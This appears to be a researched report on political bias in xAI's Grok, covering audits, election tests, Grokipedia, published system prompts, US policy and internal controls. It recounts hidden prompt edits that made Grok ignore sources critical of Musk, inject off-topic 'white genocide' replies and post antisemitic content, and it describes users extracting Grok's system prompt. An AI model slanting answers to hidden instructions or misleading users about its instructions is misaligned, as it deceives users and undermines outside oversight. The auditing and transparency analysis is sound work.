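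The method's sensitivity would be a problem in practice, because Levin and colleagues had found that even typing errors in a prompt can trigger it. An auditor who ran it every week at the 5% threshold would expect two or three false alarms a year unless they corrected for repeated testing. A weekly check could also have missed the July 2025 update, which was live for only 16 hours. Kröger and Barkett tested only prompt edits, but a chatbot with a search step may also change its answers when the news changes.

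An alarm means that the answers differ. Somebody still has to read them to find out which way they moved, and reading them won't show why. A company might have wanted the new slant, or might have caused it by accident while making replies shorter. Proving intent takes other evidence, such as the wording of the instruction, a record of who approved it, or an admission like the one Babuschkin made in February.

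### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), the largest of the 2026 studies, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with products from six companies. Each simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked about a topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models from different developers then scored the replies. One topic, pineapple on pizza, served as a control. All six systems agreed with the user about pizza, so a system that held back on abortion was still capable of agreeing with a user.

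On abortion, GPT sided with every user, Google's Gemma refused everyone, and Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. The older Grok 3 had accommodated both. Timoneda describes Grok 4.3 as the more conservative of the two, although its average position stayed flat, so a study that reported only the average would have missed the change. Grok also accommodated users on gun control, on which they had expressed no view, and it gave way to climate sceptics more than the other systems did.

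Random assignment makes this strong evidence that Grok 4.3 treats conservatives and liberals differently on abortion, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 are different underlying models, and xAI could have changed the prompt, the training examples or the filters between them. Timoneda writes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a behaviour. xAI may have wanted Grok to stop agreeing with liberals. It may equally have trained Grok to avoid flattering users in general and had more success with one side than the other.

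### The 2026 election test

In October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for. The studio, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, used the companies' APIs with web search on and asked three times about each of 479 races for Congress and governor. Convovo required one name and added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding," according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which reproduces the question. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the fullest account of the results, based on Convovo's published data.

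| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with search on | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Picks for the preferred party | 952 Republican (92%) | 1,082 Democrat (97%) |
| Races refused all three times, search off and candidates listed | 441 of 479 | 43 of 479 |

Many news reports gave the 92% as a share of all Grok's answers, but it excludes refusals and recommendations of independents. Across all answers, Grok recommended the Republican about two-thirds of the time, and GPT recommended the Democrat about three-quarters of the time. That is still a very large difference, and local politics did little to reduce it. Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

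OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface (API) and did not show what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is partly fair, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the question. But Parikh said that simple prompts got the apps to recommend candidates, and that these recommendations were fairly close to the API results, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). xAI did not respond to TechCrunch in time for its story on the study.

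In a pilot of 30 races with search switched off, Grok refused to choose 27 times and picked the Democrat in the other three, while GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican. Parikh concluded that GPT's choices came largely from its weights, whereas Grok's depended mostly on what it searched for and found. Consistent with this, Grok's searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. GPT relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

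Parikh's conclusion may still be too simple. Grok may have had a preference even when it refused to state one without looking something up. As 林 points out, the full test without search also gave the models the candidates' names and parties, so Convovo had changed two things at once. Grok also writes its own search queries, so a preference from training or from a prompt could affect what it searches for. It looked up immigration, taxes, energy and crime where GPT more often looked up health care and abortion. Nor does Grok always read conservative sites. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources that five models used for voters' questions about Senate races and found that Grok used the New York Times a great deal. Its choice of sources seems to depend heavily on the question.

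Grok also receives some text that nobody outside the company has seen. Convovo added no system prompt of its own, yet every Grok request contained about 1,240 extra input tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The researchers could neither read nor remove these tokens, which would amount to roughly 900 words of English. Begeek treats them as possible hidden instructions, and they may be, but they could also be directions for using the search tool, which a model with web access needs, with no political content. The Times's test of "Unprompted Grok" may have included similar text too, if the API was already adding it in 2025.

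Convovo's study cannot attribute Grok's Republican picks to a prompt edit because it had no earlier version of Grok for comparison and no way to run the model without the hidden text. Grok's training, the hidden text, the search tool and the contents of the web could each have contributed.

### Grokipedia and the candidates Musk backed

Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes and the company launched in October 2025, is one place to check whether Musk is using xAI's products to help particular politicians. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with those on Wikipedia, using a classifier, a program that estimates how likely it is that each sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion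 ban, while Grokipedia opens its version with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's estimate that the author is conservative is almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

In February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among Democrats the figure was 53%, and their average barely moved. Koch and Posztos explain the difference by the politicians' own ideology. For 1,022 of them they had a standard left–right score calculated from votes in Congress. The more conservative a politician's record, the more conservative the biography's author seemed, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia (a slope of 0.437, against 0.210 on Wikipedia). Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies were therefore further left for the most liberal politicians and further right for the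 most conservative. At a score of zero, midway between the two sides, the biography still shifts right by 0.067, and on the fitted line the shift turns leftward only below about −0.3.

Musk's political committee, America PAC, had reported spending more than $270 million over the 2024 and 2026 elections. If Grokipedia favoured the committee's candidates, their biographies should have moved further right than those of similar Republicans. The biographies of the 27 Republicans in races where the committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparably contested races without its money. Chance could easily produce that difference of 0.016. With so few candidates, the comparison could have missed a small bias, but the data rule out an extra shift of more than 0.072, about half the shift for other Republicans.

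This is evidence against one narrow kind of influence by the owner, favouring the candidates he funds. It does not show whether xAI shaped the model's general outlook to suit Musk, because such a change would affect all these Republicans alike. The classifier also has trouble distinguishing text that takes a politician's side from text that describes the politician's positions in more detail. Koch and Posztos did not get another company's model to write the same biographies, so they could not tell whether the stretching is peculiar to Grok. They suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which it could do without anyone at xAI asking for it.

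## Who may set a chatbot's politics, and how outsiders could check

Outside tests can show that Grok's answers have changed, but outsiders need to see xAI's instructions to the model to know whether the company intended the change. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish those instructions and did so for a while.

### The GitHub repository

xAI put its prompts in a public GitHub repository named grok-prompts. The files covered the Grok 3 chat assistant, the summaries in its DeepSearch research feature, the "Grok Explain" function on X and the @grok reply bot, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page from a site that tracks open-source projects. Few competitors offered anything similar. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* names xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies with public prompts that May.

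The repository failed its first serious test in July, when xAI blamed the antisemitic posts partly on a line that had never appeared in the published history. GitHub keeps every earlier version of a file, so xAI could not have published the line and later overwritten it. Someone at the company had to copy prompts to the repository by hand, which Willison called "clearly not adequate for the job" in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. He wanted the repository to update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. With manual copying, an employee can forget to publish a line or choose to leave it out, and an outsider can't tell which happened.

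xAI kept publishing through the autumn. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies from that November, credits xAI with regularly releasing full prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers released none for their leading systems. By then the repository also held the "prefix" text that xAI inserts ahead of requests sent through its API. The unreadable tokens in the October 2026 election test may therefore be a later version of something xAI used to publish.

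Then the updates stopped. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse listed the last change as six months old and marked the project "inactive". xAI had started releasing Grok 4.20 around the end of February, so the public files were older than the product. This probably explains why Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts of its chat products. He seems to have been right about current prompts, though his claim was literally wrong because xAI's old files were still public.

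### What a complete prompt would leave out

If xAI published every prompt as soon as it went live, users could spot an instruction like February's, but xAI could still shape Grok's politics in training. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes Grok's rightward shift in 2025 to fine-tuning, while in the New York Times test, prompt edits alone were enough to change the answers. Both may have contributed, but published prompts would reveal only the prompt edits.

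The search step has its own hidden settings. Ranking software selects which posts and pages reach the model, so a company could promote some sources and bury others without changing the prompt. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) allege in *Comments of Free Press* that Grok favours posts by users who pay for X's blue check mark. If so, the ranking alone could produce that preference.

Upstream code is harder still to inspect. The files on GitHub are templates with blanks that other software fills in for each conversation. In July 2025 that software added old instructions to the reply bot's input, so even an up-to-date copy of the intended prompt would have misled anyone who relied on it. Published prompts can also be incomplete. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

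Users can try to check a published prompt by extracting the deployed one, but publication makes that check less reliable. In July 2025 an anonymous subscriber reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the version on xAI's $300-a-month plan, refused to reveal its prompt. Another user then got it to print what looked like the prompt, which suggested that the refusal was only a display fault. But Willison pointed out that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. A chatbot with a search tool may return the published copy of its instructions, which would match the published prompt even if the chatbot were following different instructions.

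### Arguments about a company's viewpoint

Full disclosure would not settle whether xAI should give Grok any political slant. Much of the argument in 2026 took place in comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, after it proposed a policy on ideological bias in AI.

The legal case for leaving companies alone is strong. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech, so the First Amendment generally protects them. It cites Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which the Supreme Court rejected Texas's claim that it could correct an anti-conservative skew on social media. It also notes that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have required him to judge the news itself.

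The *Comments* (2026) by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that developers cannot turn a trained model into a useful chatbot without deciding which answers are better. Every such chatbot therefore contains somebody's judgments, and if a regulator ordered a company to remove them, the company would have no neutral version to go back to.

On this view, users who dislike one chatbot's politics can choose another. Conservatives already have Arya, from the social network Gab, and Truth Search, from Trump's Truth Social. But users need to know how each product leans to choose sensibly, and Brookings found that branding is a poor guide. Its researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times. Arya scored as firmly conservative, though its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions. Truth Search cited conservative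 outlets but scored on the left in both quizzes. Grok had moved right on one quiz, while the other classed it as an "establishment liberal". Competition also does little for people who never chose Grok but see @grok's replies under other users' posts.

xAI makes a different case for itself. It doesn't claim a right to be slanted. It says that its rivals are slanted and Grok is not. A spokesperson told Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and that "the woke mind virus" had "lobotomized" every other major model. Musk posted screenshots in which chatbots had to say whether America is on stolen land. ChatGPT and Claude said yes, Gemini called the answer complex, and Grok said no.

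xAI has a point about its rivals. Most tests find that the leading chatbots lean left, and Brookings accepts that developers have sometimes caused this deliberately. A company that pushes its own model rightward could fairly say it is moving towards the centre. But the examples in xAI's marketing don't demonstrate that. In another comparison, users asked whether Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran. Grok said yes, ChatGPT said no, and Claude and Gemini declined to choose. Grok's yes is no more neutral than ChatGPT's no. OpenAI told Miller that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias, but that figure comes from the company's own test, which Brookings says outsiders cannot reproduce.

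Under the FTC's draft, a company may give its chatbot a viewpoint if it tells people. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, reads the draft as letting companies build a "woke" chatbot as long as they don't claim or imply that it is anything else. This rule is appealing because it targets concealment without restricting the viewpoint itself. People who know that a chatbot leans one way can discount its answers or ask a different chatbot.

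Szóka and colleagues reply that an agency can't declare a promise of objectivity false without first deciding what an objective answer would be. In July 2025, for example, Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and he suggested that this might be consumer fraud, The New Republic reports. A general disclosure may also give users too little information. The label "non-woke" indicates roughly which way xAI wants Grok to lean, but to learn in February 2025 that Grok was discarding sources critical of Musk, users needed to see the instruction itself.

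Brookings wants widely used chatbots to be as even-handed as their makers can manage. It concedes that complete neutrality is impossible because training data are biased and a moderate position is still a position. But developers can have chatbots present several reasonable views and decline some questions, test for bias in ways others can repeat, and spare users "the whims of one-off edits". This matters more as people increasingly treat chatbots as reference works. The New Republic retells a New York Times story about a California voter who uploaded a ballot to Claude and asked which candidates fitted his values. However, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and the industry has no shared test of political bias. Balance can also make an answer worse when one side has its facts wrong.

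Other critics worry about private control itself. The investor Paul Graham raised this concern during the May incident, and Jindia and colleagues use Grok as their main example of the harm a company can do. A newspaper owner who wants to change the paper's position on South Africa needs editors and reporters to cooperate, and readers can compare today's paper with yesterday's. Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May changed its replies across X before dawn. A company with moderate politics would have the same power.

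Taking control of a chatbot's politics away from its owner is hard because the obvious body to do it is the government. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation call concentration in the AI industry "a genuine concern" but would respond with competition law, not rules about chatbots' answers. Jindia and colleagues say they don't want the FTC to apply its policy to Grok. They ask for transparency and audits of all AI tools, which would let outsiders see the owner's choices but leave the owner free to make them.

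### What US policy requires

Federal policy began with the government's own purchases. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after xAI disabled the @grok account, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately encode partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

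The order requires vendors to be open about any ideological judgments they build in. They can comply by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, test results "or other relevant documentation", so a vendor can keep its prompt private and hand over something else. A vendor that publishes its prompt must still meet the order's truth-seeking principle. Every ideology the order names as a problem is associated with the left, and the Brennan Center (2025) argued that in practice companies would have to conform to the administration's own ideology.

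The purchasing guidance that followed in December, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires less than the order might suggest. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides and a way to report biased answers. System prompts are only on a second, optional list for agencies that want more information. Vendors give these documents to the agency, not to the public.

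The guidance suggests that agencies consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features, but it does not clearly require a vendor to report an overnight prompt edit. It also exempts national security systems, and that exemption may cover some of the Pentagon's work with xAI. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for treating existing contracts leniently.

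The FTC's proposal of 1 July 2026 covers more than government contracts. The FTC argues that companies that distort a chatbot's answers for "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be deceiving consumers, in breach of the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. It reasons that customers expect accuracy because AI companies advertise it. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) quotes this reasoning and calls the policy unconstitutional.

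The February edit fits this theory closely, because xAI was promoting Grok as truth-seeking while an undisclosed instruction made it ignore sources critical of its owner. Yet The New Republic found that the FTC's statement mentions xAI only once, in a footnote on how companies advertise accuracy. The footnote quotes advertising that calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion", which PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* also reports. The FTC's example of a company that might be tempted to distort its answers was Anthropic, and its source was a Fox News story about one employee's 2023 paper.

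The FTC used a hypothetical case when it had a confirmed one. It could answer that a policy statement sets out a rule and need not list offenders, and that xAI quickly reversed an edit it said nobody had approved, but neither point explains that choice. The FTC also singled out Colorado's AI law as a source of ideological distortion, a law xAI had sued to overturn in the spring with the Justice Department's support, as The New Republic notes.

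The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-leads the White House task force on AI, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry 2026). The task force oversees a voluntary accord that SpaceX, which now owns Grok's maker, signed in September 2026 with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It set deadlines in early December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, but faces no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal 2026).

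These commitments do not clearly cover prompt edits. The auditors' job is to "monitor model safety", a phrase quoted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, reports that the companies must also produce a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. This suggests that the accord focuses more on dangerous capabilities than on political slant. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, and these could include rules on who may change a system prompt.

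### Four controls applied to the 2025 incidents

Such rules can be simple. Suppose xAI had used four controls throughout 2025. A second person had to approve every change. A log that nobody could erase recorded who changed what. Software tested each new version with a fixed set of questions before release and blocked it if the answers were bad. Finally, xAI automatically published the deployed prompt on GitHub.

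| | February: sources on Musk and Trump | May: "white genocide" replies | July: restored instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second approver | Probably stops it | Stops it if nobody can bypass the check | May miss it |
| Permanent log | Identifies the editor | Identifies the editor and keeps the wording | Helps to find the fault |
| Pre-release tests | Catch it only with the right question | Catch it | Probably catch it |
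| Automatic publication | Exposes it | Exposes it if the edit was in the prompt | Exposes it only if it copies the full input |

Babuschkin said an employee made the February edit without asking anyone. A mandatory second approver would have read a sentence that protected the company's owner by name, and would probably have objected. But if a reviewer saw the edit and missed the problem, as The Decoder also reported, xAI already had this control and it failed. Tests would have helped only if they included a question about who spreads misinformation. Automatic publication of the prompt would have exposed the sentence without anyone having to extract it through questions to Grok.

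The May edit got past an existing review process, so another written rule would have added nothing. The software would have had to reject any change without two approvals. Tests would have easily caught the fault, since Grok was bringing up South Africa under posts about baseball and HBO, but only if the editor could not skip them too. The log would have been most useful in this case, because xAI has never disclosed who made the change or how it was worded. Publishing Grok's prompt might not have revealed the instruction if Colin Fraser was right that it went to a separate model that prepared material for Grok.

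A second approver would have helped least in July. An engineer reviewing the code update might have seen nothing about political correctness, because the update brought back text stored elsewhere. Automatic publication of the official prompt file would have missed the restored lines for the same reason. To expose them, the publishing system would have had to copy the company's instructions as the model received them, after all the other software had run. Tests were the best defence. If xAI had run the updated bot on a few dozen hostile threads, it would probably have seen within minutes what users saw the next day. Of these safeguards, only tests could also have caught Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, since it had no instruction to make them.

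None of these controls restrains an owner who approves the edit. In the case of Musk's overnight fix to Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization, the second approver would have been his employee. The log would have recorded an authorised change, and the tests would have passed because the new answer was the one he wanted. If he made the change in the prompt, publication might have revealed it, but he could also have ordered the company to stop publishing.
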